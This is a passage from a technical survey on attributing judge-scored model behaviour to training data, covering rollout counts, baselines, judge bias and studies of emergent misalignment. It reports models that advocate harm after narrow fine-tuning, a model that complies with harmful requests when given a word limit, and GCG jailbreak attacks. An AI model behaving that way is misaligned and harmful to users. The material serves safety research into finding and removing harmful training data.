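If the prompts are a sample from a wider population, the choice of prompts adds variance that extra rollouts on the same prompts do not remove. With a budget of 500 rollouts, 100 prompts with five rollouts each will usually give a less noisy result than 10 prompts with 50 each. Every prompt needs at least two rollouts so that they can be compared with each other.

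Similar training examples also share errors, because all examples are scored on the same rollouts. An unlucky draw of rollouts shifts their scores in the same direction, so averaging the scores of a thousand near-identical documents does not remove the error.

### How a baseline lowers the variance

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the variance of the attribution estimate but not its expected value. Suppose a judge's scores r average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and the size of I is unrelated to r. The average of r² is then 50, but the average of (r − 7)² is 1, so the estimate without the baseline needs roughly 50 times as many rollouts for the same precision.

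For rewards of 0 or 1 with success rate p, centring multiplies the variance by about 1 − p. This cuts the variance tenfold at p = 0.9, but by only 5% at p = 0.05, where help is most needed. CUPID's returns of +1 and −1 work like 0 or 1 rewards with a fixed baseline of one half. Agia and colleagues found that scoring failures as 0 instead of −1 also worked but might take more rollouts. By the same arithmetic, scoring failures as 0 takes more rollouts when the success rate is above 25% and fewer when it is below.

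Another baseline can reduce variance more than the mean reward does. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the baseline that minimises the variance of the whole gradient. For a single training example, the same derivation gives E[r I²]/E[I²], the average reward with each rollout weighted by its squared influence.

*ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a case where subtracting the mean reward increases the variance of the gradient estimate. A model picks the right one of two actions with probability p, and only the right action earns a reward of 1. The gradient of log-probability with respect to the log-odds is 1−p for the right action and −p for the wrong one. At p = 0.9, subtracting the mean reward gives terms of 0.01 for a right action and 0.81 for a wrong one, so the estimate depends on how many of the rare errors are sampled. Its variance is 64 times what it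 would be without a baseline. A baseline of 0.1 makes both terms equal to the true gradient, 0.09, so the variance is zero.

The noise is less extreme for language models writing long answers. Pan and colleagues measured the gradient's variance over 4,096 rollouts on maths problems, for models of three sizes. A baseline predicted by a separate model lowered the variance by about 30%.

### Ranking takes fewer rollouts than measuring

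Suppose a training example's true influence is 0.05, and estimates of it from single rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging about 270 rollouts is enough to get the sign right 95% of the time. Getting within 10% of the true value 95% of the time takes about 38,000 rollouts.

Agia and colleagues make this argument for CUPID, which only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. They tested it on the three RoboMimic tasks by using 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 rollouts to select demonstrations, averaging over three seeds. The results stabilized at 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square, and at 50 to 100 on Transport, the hardest task and the one where curation mattered most.

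These numbers are encouraging, but the measure is indirect. Agia and colleagues tracked the average human quality label of the selected demonstrations, which can stay steady even as the selection changes. They did not retrain policies at each number of rollouts, and they used at most 100 rollouts, so it is hard to tell whether the average for Transport had fully settled.

The pools were also small, at 300 demonstrations per task. If no example has any influence and the errors are independent, the highest of 300 scores is typically 2.9 standard errors above zero, and the highest of a million is about 4.9. Finding the few most influential documents in a large corpus therefore takes more rollouts than separating better from worse among a few hundred demonstrations.

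### When success is rare

At a success rate of 5%, ten rollouts all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The centred rewards are then all zero, so about 30 out of 50 such prompts contribute nothing. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that all m rollouts get the same reward as pᵐ + (1−p)ᵐ, where p is the success rate.

| Success rate | 4 rollouts | 10 rollouts | 50 rollouts |
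|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The zeros don't bias the estimate as long as they stay in the average. Reinforcement learning pipelines often discard prompts whose rollouts all got the same reward, but doing so here would change the metric. With ten rollouts per prompt, it would multiply the expected contribution of a prompt with a 5% success rate by 2.5 and leave that of a prompt with a 50% success rate almost unchanged.

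Estimates are less precise when a prompt's success rate p is close to 0 or 1. If the difference in influence between correct and incorrect rollouts is the same for every prompt, the number of rollouts needed for a given relative error is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)). A prompt with a 5% success rate then needs about five times as many rollouts as one at 50%, and a prompt at 1% needs 25 times as many. Averaging over only the successful rollouts, which attributes the log of the success rate, does not solve this problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this average is very noisy when successes are few, and subtracts the average gradient over all rollouts to reduce the noise.

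*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards limits the size of its gradient in GRPO-style training. Prompts with mixed results can therefore contribute most. When a metric averages over prompts of varying difficulty and the total number of rollouts is fixed, noise is lowest if each prompt gets rollouts roughly in proportion to √(p(1−p)), where p is its success rate. A prompt with a 50% success rate then gets about 2.3 times as many rollouts as one at 5%. If the metric covers only hard prompts, there are no other prompts to take rollouts from, so reducing the noise requires a larger total.

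Finding the informative prompts also takes compute. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that filtering after sampling still requires generating every discarded rollout, and instead predicts difficulty beforehand. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that use a prompt's rewards from earlier in training. For attribution, a small pilot sample can set the number of rollouts, but it is safer to compute the scores from fresh rollouts. Stopping whenever the pilot fails and reusing the pilot otherwise gives hard prompts too little weight on average.

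No allocation of samples helps if the success rate is exactly zero, but a rate of zero is hard to confirm. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems on which a small model either succeeded in all of 512 rollouts or failed in all of them. Even after 512 straight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.6%.

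A graded reward can give a program 0.7 instead of 0 for passing seven of ten unit tests, so rollouts can differ in reward even when none fully succeeds. The drawback is that the metric now measures partial credit, so training data that teaches a model to pass the easy tests will score well even if it never helps the model pass them all.

One can sample rollouts from a model that succeeds more often, such as the original model with a hint in its prompt, and multiply each rollout's contribution by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling model. The estimate stays correct on average if the sampling model can produce every output the original can. But p(y)/q(y) is a product of per-token ratios, and Pan and colleagues note that such weights can have high variance for long outputs. If the log of each token's ratio varies independently with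 a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1,000 weighted rollouts are about as informative as 370 ordinary ones at 100 tokens, but only about 7 at 500 tokens.

### When every rollout fails

If every possible rollout earns the same reward c, the gradient of expected reward is c times E[∇log p], which is zero, and no small change in the training data can alter the expected reward. A centred estimate of the gradient is exactly zero, while an uncentred estimate is noise that shrinks as rollouts accumulate.

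CUPID's box-tucking task, TuckBox, seems to contradict this. The original policy failed in all 25 trials, yet CUPID's scores still led to a much better policy. Although 25 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 11%, successes outside those trials cannot explain the scores because they were not used in the calculation.

Two details of the implementation matter here. CUPID subtracts no mean, so each failed rollout kept its return of −1. Centring would have set every score to zero, and so would scoring failures as 0. The other detail is the squared noise prediction that stands in for the policy's log-probability. Write v for a demonstration's influence on a rollout, computed this way. The score then estimates

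E[r v] = Cov(r, v) + E[r] E[v]

E[v] is zero with true log-probabilities, so the score is just the covariance, but E[v] can be nonzero with the squared noise prediction. If every return is −1, the covariance is zero and the score is −E[v].

So the TuckBox scores cannot have measured influence on expected return. They most likely measured how similar a demonstration's gradients were to those of the policy's own actions, with a minus sign because those actions had failed. The policy slid the box in every rollout, so the sliding demonstrations scored lowest, and removing them left a larger share of demonstrations in which the robot picks the box up.

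This heuristic is sensible, and it worked, but it depends on the data containing a better alternative. If a third group of demonstrations had shown another strategy that also fails, the scores would not have separated it from picking up the box, because both are unlike sliding.

The same term appears to a lesser degree whenever CUPID's returns do not average zero. On the bookshelf task, the policy succeeded 44% of the time and the mean return was −0.12, so the covariance could dominate. On Lift, the policy already succeeded every time and the mean return was +1, so the scores again reflected only resemblance to typical behaviour. The Lift ranking settled within 50 rollouts, but it therefore provides no evidence about how quickly influence on success can be estimated.

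Zhu and colleagues used ten real-robot rollouts for TUCO that also had identical rewards, but these rollouts were selected because they succeeded, and such a selection can still carry a signal about the success rate. TuckBox's failures were unfiltered, so they didn't provide that signal.

### Random judge error and systematic judge bias

Random error in a judge's score averages out with more data, but systematic error does not. Random error has an average of zero for any given answer, so it is unrelated to a training example's influence on that answer and only raises the number of rollouts needed. If true quality varies within a prompt with a standard deviation of 2 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate needs about 25% more rollouts. Judging each answer several times reduces only the judge's random error, while additional rollouts also average out the variation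 in true quality. Repeated judging is therefore worthwhile mainly when generating a rollout takes more compute than judging it.

If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and reverses 10% of them at random, every influence shrinks by 20%, however many rollouts there are. This doesn't change the ranking if the error rate is the same everywhere.

If a judge is systematically biased, the attribution scores include that bias. Suppose a judge adds half a point for every 100 extra words. One training example raises the true quality of answers by 0.10 points, and another makes them 30 words longer without improving them. The second example gets a score of 0.15 and ranks higher, and more samples only make this ranking more certain. Centring removes a bias that is the same for all answers to a prompt, such as harshness on one topic, but not a bias that favours some answers over others.

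### Checking whether a ranking is reliable

Most checks recompute the scores with different weights on the same rollouts. TUCO stores every training example's influence on every rollout, so these checks need almost no extra compute. Without those stored influences, each check takes another inverse-Hessian step and another comparison with the training data.

A split-half test divides each prompt's rollouts into two halves, centres the rewards within each half, and ranks the training examples once with each half. If the two sets of scores have a correlation c of 0.5, two independent full-sized samples would correlate at about 0.67, from the formula 2c/(1+c). It helps to compare the top of the two rankings separately, because they can differ on the few examples one intends to remove even when the overall correlation is good. Without centring, the test can be misleading. On a task like Lift,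 the scores from the two halves would correlate well but reflect something other than influence on success.

Paulo and colleagues report a broader version of this check in their work on emergent misalignment. Scores from models trained with different seeds had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, which also reflect variation between training runs.

Computing scores from some questions and testing them on others shows whether the ranking depends on the questions chosen. Paulo and colleagues computed scores from 22, 36 or all 44 of their questions, sorted the training data into tenths by score, and trained a model on each tenth. The relationship between score and misalignment was very similar in all three cases. With ten answers per question, 220 rollouts therefore ranked groups of 590 examples about as well as 440 did, though ranking single examples may require more.

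Rescoring the same rollouts with another judge separates the judge's contribution from sampling noise. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between the scores of their judge, Qwen 3 32B, and those of GPT-4.1-mini. Removing a sentence from the judge's prompt that said the model might be harmful made little difference. These results support the scores more than the attribution, which uses only differences between answers to the same question. Two judges can agree on which questions draw harmful answers but disagree on which answers to the same question are more harmful. They can also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so a sample of human ratings is a stronger check.

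**Shuffled rewards.** Randomly reassigning the rewards among each prompt's rollouts and recomputing the attribution scores, a hundred times or more, shows what scores arise when rewards are unrelated to the answers. A large training set will contain some high scores by chance, so the highest real score should be compared with the highest score from each shuffle. The test also exposes the TuckBox problem, because shuffling identical rewards leaves the scores unchanged. It cannot detect judge bias, because shuffling breaks the link between answers and rewards whether or not the judge is biased.

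## Tracing judge-scored behaviour in language models

Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data also behaves harmfully on unrelated questions, is the main test case for attributing judge-scored behaviour. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code also advocated harm to humans. Training on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes, did not have this effect. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and career advice.

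The evaluation questions are open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They have no correct answer, so a judge model's score defines the behaviour. The training examples look nothing like the answers they lead to, which makes it hard to find the responsible data by searching for similar text. But the datasets contain only a few thousand examples, so researchers can check an attribution by retraining.

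### Removing the most influential bad advice

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and trained similar models on bad advice about cars and education. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The judge rated more than 95% of the original model's answers as aligned. After the model was trained on the career data, about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

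To attribute this change, they used Bergson and the sampling estimator to combine the fine-tuned model's answers, ten for each of the 44 questions, into a single query gradient. They weighted each answer by its centred judge score.

They compared this query with each training example's gradient in two ways. One used EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian. The other, gradient cosine, left out the Hessian and scaled all gradients to unit length, so an example could not rank highly just because its gradient was large.

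For each removal test, Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. They compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked examples by the probability it assigned to that label.

| Career advice removed before training | Misaligned answers |
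|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| 20% WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Each row covers about 5,300 answers, 440 from each of twelve models, so sampling error in the answers is roughly one percentage point, far smaller than the 15-point gap between removing the highest- and lowest-influence examples. On the car and education data, the gap was also larger for influence scores than for WildGuard. Gradient cosine did nearly as well as EK-FAC, but ranking examples by length or training loss had little or no predictive value. Repeating some of the remaining examples so that every model trained for the same number of steps barely changed the results.

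Removing bad advice can make a model worse because influence scores are relative to the rest of the training set. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so their influences do too. Some examples must therefore have negative influence, even in a dataset that contains only bad advice. For the same reason, removing a random fifth of the examples should have no effect to first order, which matches the result in the table.

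Training on only the lowest-scoring 5% of examples still produced misalignment rates of about 20%, compared with up to 60% for the highest-scoring 5%, so a low score doesn't mean that an example is harmless. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data into tenths by score and trained a model on each, the top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom tenth about 20 points below. The rate mostly fell from one tenth to the next, so the scores are informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at its ends.

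Part of the difference comes from how well the examples teach the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice on the training subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. The scores therefore partly reflect how strongly an example teaches bad advice on that subject, as well as how far the behaviour generalises to others.

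Paulo and colleagues could not establish what makes an example influential. One of the highest-scoring examples advises a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. A low-scoring one recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The researchers asked a language model to rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

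The influence ranking also depends on the model, unlike a harmfulness rating, which depends only on the example. For the car advice dataset, scores from different models mostly had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Using scores computed on another model could still reduce misalignment in OLMo, but OLMo's own scores generally worked best.

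### Replacing the judge with a direction in the activations

Another approach replaces the judge's score with a differentiable quantity inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. Some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Researchers can find a trait's direction by comparing activations from prompts that ask for the trait with those from prompts that ask for its opposite.

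In Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues use the projection of the activations onto such a direction v as the measurement function:

f(θ) = vᵀ a(x, θ)

Here x is a test question together with an answer, and a is the activation vector at a chosen layer. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of these activations with respect to the parameters. The gradient of f is then J(x)ᵀv, and the influence of training example z is

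−vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐℓ(z)

where ∇ₐℓ(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations on z.

This measurement function needs neither a differentiable judge nor a derivative through the choice of words, because the answer in x is fixed. But it measures how the model represents an existing harmful answer, while the behaviour of interest is how often the model writes one. It also misses changes in layers above the chosen one, since they cannot affect that layer's activations. Kowal and colleagues still used the judge to pick the one or five sampled answers that showed the trait most strongly.

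They also derive two cheaper methods. Replacing H⁻¹ and the product J(x)J(z)ᵀ with identity matrices leaves −vᵀ∇ₐℓ(z), which measures whether training on z pushes the activations towards v. If y is the training answer and y′ is the answer the model would currently give to the same prompt q, the push is roughly from the activations for y′ towards those for y. This gives a score called Projection Difference,

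vᵀ[a(q, y) − a(q, y′)]

Dropping the second term gives Vector Filter, which only measures how strongly the training example itself activates the direction.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods exclude estimating the Hessian. The methods that need less compute also work on the original model, so a developer can use them before any fine-tuning.

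Replacing J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity discards information about how a parameter update from one text affects the activations on another. The test question drops out of the formula, so each training example has the same predicted effect on every question. This is a poor assumption for emergent misalignment, where training on one subject changes behaviour on another.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and scored the models for an "evil" trait. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Concept Influence separated harmless from harmful data best on all four. The methods that need less computation beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. On the maths data, Vector Filter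 sometimes failed completely.

Training on some of the selected subsets also had a stronger effect than training on the full dataset. The full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while a small, highly ranked part of it gave about 10.

The advantage over influence functions doesn't show that a direction works better than a judge's centred scores. The influence functions in this comparison measured the log-probability of the one or five most harmful answers, without subtracting anything for the harmless ones. Such a query also picks up features that the harmful answers share with all the others. In one example, the test answer described violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, and the influence function pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief. Paulo and colleagues' centred query should cancel many of these shared features.

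Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. This is encouraging for Vector Filter, which needs less compute, although all the evil scores are low on a scale of 100. Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient-based methods when the training and test subjects differ a lot, and the methods that need less compute when they are close.

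A misalignment direction taken from one model can also be wrong for another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the activations of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model more misaligned, although removing its own misalignment direction made it less misaligned. Attribution based on the first direction could therefore rank the medical data misleadingly.

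Even an activation direction that controls a behaviour may not identify the training data behind it. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) studied a model fine-tuned on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Adding a "reckless advisor" direction to the original model's activations raised the judge's recklessness score by 12.8 points, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations lowered the score by 9.2. But when one harmful and one harmless training example were picked at random, the harmful one had the higher projection onto the direction only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The direction mostly tracked confident, concrete instructions, which good advice can also contain.

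### Activation differences in preference training

Activation-based attribution has worked well when the training data contain the unwanted behaviour directly. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Goodfire, 2026) traces a problem that nobody had planted in the data. OLMo 2 7B was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers to each prompt. After DPO, it was much more likely to comply with a harmful request if the prompt included a formatting instruction. For example, it had always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when asked to use no more than 50 words.

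To build the direction, Goodfire collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each prompt, they used the pre-DPO model to compute activations for both responses, subtracted those for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and then averaged the differences across prompts. They represented each training pair in the same way, subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its difference and the average.

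The highest-ranked pairs mostly combined a harmful or explicit request with detailed instructions, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. Goodfire then changed the data, retrained the model, and measured harmful compliance on 120 prompts from real users, with 100 answers to each.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs | 63% |
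| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The last figure is for the most effective of four sets of models, each chosen with a different ranking. Removing the 30,000 pairs did not reduce performance on maths or instruction-following tests, but swapping the answers slightly lowered the maths score.

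The activation method beat both a gradient-based method and a judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers in each pair. But both alternatives did better at the smallest removal size, 3,000 pairs, so the activation scores seem most useful for finding a large group of pairs. Computing these scores took about 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost roughly $30. The gradient method took 128 hours, and the judge cost $500.

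The method suits this problem because the behaviour and the training pairs are both contrasts between complying and refusing. In emergent misalignment, the training data is insecure code, which does not resemble the resulting behaviour, such as expressing a wish to rule the world.

### Broad behaviours that filtering did not remove

Results are much less encouraging for traits that a model acquires in general assistant training. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee studied seven of them in OLMo 3 7B:

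- bold and other structured formatting
- "on the one hand, on the other hand" framing
- references to ethical frameworks
- a liberal lean
- answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They took a version of the model that had not yet had assistant training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples. They then scored each example's contribution to each behaviour using EK-FAC, activation differences, a probe, and a judge that read the documents. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of answers that strongly show or strongly lack the behaviour. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing examples at random.

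Targeted removal clearly reduced only one of the seven behaviours, refusal. For the other six, it generally did no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the training documents contained language like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% of documents that ranked highest for this behaviour didn't make the model use such language less.

Rosser and Lee's explanation is that fine-tuning mostly elicits these behaviours instead of teaching them. The model may already have learned an assistant persona that includes them, and almost any assistant data can bring it out. When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared, but refusal did not increase. Adding the documents that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal brought refusal back.

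Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the experiment with an earlier version of OLMo 3, from before a training stage with many reasoning and instruction examples. Removal was somewhat more effective there, especially for validating feelings, as expected if the later version had already learned the persona. They still found the effect surprisingly small.

The metric may account for part of the result. Before fine-tuning, the model often failed to address the question, and only 14.5% of its answers were usable as an assistant's reply. Fine-tuning raised this to 49%. Scores for ethical references or balanced framing rise when a model starts answering questions, so nearly any example that teaches it to answer will raise them. In one case, a model retrained after removal made fewer references to ethical frameworks because it had failed to become an assistant and scored low on everything. Measuring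 a behaviour only among usable answers would separate changes in that behaviour from changes in the model's general ability to answer.

If a behaviour depends equally on all the training data, removing any tenth of the data has about the same effect, and an accurate attribution method would give every example nearly the same score. Removing the top-ranked examples would then work no better than removing random ones. That makes the method useless for filtering the data, but its attributions may still be accurate. It would be a mistake to treat the top-ranked examples as the main causes of the behaviour when their scores barely differ from the rest.

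### Why EK-FAC did poorly on a mixed dataset

Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a problem where the source of misalignment was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. For each method, they then removed the half of the data it ranked highest for misalignment.

| Method used to remove 6,000 examples | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
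|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge reading the documents | 97% | 0% |

Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal could be due to chance. EK-FAC found slightly more of the financial advice than activation differences did, but the model trained on the data left after its removals was twice as misaligned. The financial examples EK-FAC missed must have contributed more to the misalignment, or the chats it removed must have done more to counteract the financial advice.

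The explanation could be the measurement function, the query whose gradient EK-FAC used. Rosser and Lee describe it only as "a set of target queries" and do not specify which answers it contained or whether they were weighted by judge scores. The usual choice would be the log-probability of some misaligned answers, without a contrast to aligned ones. If they used that, EK-FAC was estimating what makes those particular texts more likely, rather than what raises the judged rate of misalignment.

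Paulo and colleagues' centred query did better on a comparable mixture of good and bad advice. A randomly chosen bad example had a higher EK-FAC score than a randomly chosen good one 92% of the time. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, removing the higher-scoring half of the examples would remove about 84% of the bad advice, compared with 71% in Rosser and Lee's test. This suggests that the query contributed to the difference, but the two experiments also used different data and training set-ups. Running both queries on the same fine-tuned model would show whether it did.

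The estimator could also be the problem, because it approximates the Hessian and reduces a whole document to one score. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found standard influence functions ineffective at finding the training records behind toxic outputs, and scored individual tokens instead. This fits Yu and colleagues' earlier finding that averaging over a document can hide its most relevant tokens.

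Epifano compared several estimators on the same target, using the mixture of bad medical advice and chat. The test removed groups of 685 examples, retrained the model, and measured the change in the log-probability of 71 misaligned answers. An estimator's score was the rank correlation between its predicted changes and the actual ones.

| Method | 10 groups used in development | 20 new random groups |
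|---|---|---|
| Damped gradient influence, the method chosen in development | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| EK-FAC | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Judge reading the documents | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| True labels of the harmful examples | 0.15 | 0.04 |

On the new groups, random scores would fall between −0.44 and 0.44 95% of the time, so none of the methods clearly beat chance. The high correlations in the first column come partly from how Epifano formed the groups. Six of the ten groups were slices of an earlier gradient ranking, so they differed most in what gradient methods measure.

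But the second column is weak evidence against the estimators. The random groups hardly differed in their number of harmful examples, which was what mattered. Each had about 343, give or take 13. Even the true labels scored close to zero. The measured change was also noisy. Its reliability was 0.58 across five groups that Epifano retrained with a second seed, which would limit even a perfect method to a correlation of about 0.76. The limit is probably lower for random groups, because their true effects are more alike.

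The target was also a poor stand-in for the judged behaviour. Of the 71 misaligned answers, 67 were replies to a single question about gender roles. Epifano also tested three of the methods by contrasting misaligned answers with corrected ones in both the query and the target. This did not help on the new groups, where the correlations were −0.14, −0.08 and 0.08. Epifano's comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would attribute a judge score averaged over many questions, but it shows that a correlation found on specially chosen groups can vanish on random ones.

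EK-FAC's result on the financial mixture must come from a fault in the query, the estimator or both. A diffuse origin cannot explain it, because removing the financial advice eliminated the misalignment completely. For the six broad behaviours, a diffuse origin is the best explanation, because the judge and the probe failed to beat random removal even though both worked on the financial mixture. The training runs that used only coding problems also support this explanation.

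The judge provides weaker evidence than the probe. For every behaviour, the judge's instructions were to look for signs such as deference and uncritical compliance, which suit refusal and misalignment better than bold formatting. EK-FAC's failure on the broad behaviours adds little evidence, because it had also failed on the easier problem.

### Harmful-looking data and data that moves the score

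A judge that reads training documents estimates how harmful each document looks, while an attribution method estimates how the model's behaviour would change without that document. These estimates can disagree even when the judge's labels are almost perfect.

Paulo and colleagues compared WildGuard and EK-FAC on a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for EK-FAC. But removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though WildGuard's fifth contained more bad advice. The bad advice that EK-FAC selected had a larger effect, which offset the good advice it removed by mistake.

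Harmless-looking data can also weaken a model's safety. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for such data in Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe answers from a separate safety dataset, and removed the most similar 20% of examples. To reduce computation, they left out the Hessian, used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and computed gradients only in its last four layers. Scoring the whole collection took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

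They then trained three other models on the remaining data and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | 20% removed by a judge | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
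| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge used a detailed safety rubric, but removing the examples it rated worst made almost no difference. General ability scores mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The gradient method removed an unusually large share of maths solutions containing Python error messages, as well as simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that such direct examples may reinforce immediate compliance, but they have not tested this by removing only those examples.

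They also examined emergent misalignment itself, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They scored each example by how similar its gradient was to those of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Gradients can therefore link code to harmful answers that share none of its content, but the strength of the link varies greatly between models.

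The comparisons between gradient scores and a judge or classifier reading the documents now follow a rough pattern.

| Study | Training data | Gradient query | Method that changed behaviour more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | All bad advice | Sampled answers with centred judge scores | Gradient |
| Paulo and colleagues | Good and bad advice | Sampled answers with centred judge scores | Gradient, slightly |
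| Reddy and colleagues | Ordinary instruction data | Unsafe answers from another dataset | Gradient |
| Rosser and Lee | Financial advice and chat | Target queries, weighting not specified | Judge |
| Epifano | Medical advice and chat | Log-probability of 71 misaligned answers | Judge |

A judge works better when the responsible documents are visibly different from the rest, as bad medical advice is from ordinary chat, than when all the documents look equally harmful or equally harmless. The query also matters, because both of the judge's wins came against queries that were narrow or loosely specified. A biased judge can mislead either method, since its scores define the behaviour that both are meant to change.

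Epifano's result in the last row comes from rewriting examples rather than removing them. Rewriting the 685 examples that the judge rated most harmful reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 22.3%, while rewriting the 685 that the gradient method ranked highest reduced it to 25.1%. The gradient method's selection included 159 harmless chats. Scoring the data with all the attribution methods took nearly 12 hours of H100 time, while the judge cost a few dollars.

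Rewriting examples had a much larger effect than deleting them. When Epifano deleted a random quarter of the bad medical advice, misalignment fell from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing the answers in the same examples with correct ones reduced it to 19.5%. Goodfire's preference data showed a similar difference between removing pairs and swapping their answers.

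An influence score for removal therefore doesn't show which examples are most worth correcting. Yao and Liu's version of the influence formula for altered examples can estimate the effect of a correction. It uses the same query gradient, so the judge doesn't have to score any new answers.

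## Attribution when the training data are the model's own scored attempts

Online reinforcement learning has no fixed training set, so the methods described so far do not apply directly. In each round, the current model produces a batch of attempts, a scorer rewards them, and the training algorithm takes gradient steps on them. The updated model then produces the next batch. Removing one attempt therefore changes both the later parameter updates (the optimisation effect) and the model that generates the later data (the sampling effect). There is also no single training loss for the final parameters to minimise.

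### Attribution within one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the circularity by studying one round at a time, during which the batch is fixed. The paper studies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm in which a second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward from each state. The advantage Â(s, a) estimates how much better action a is in state s than the policy's average action there. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one round.

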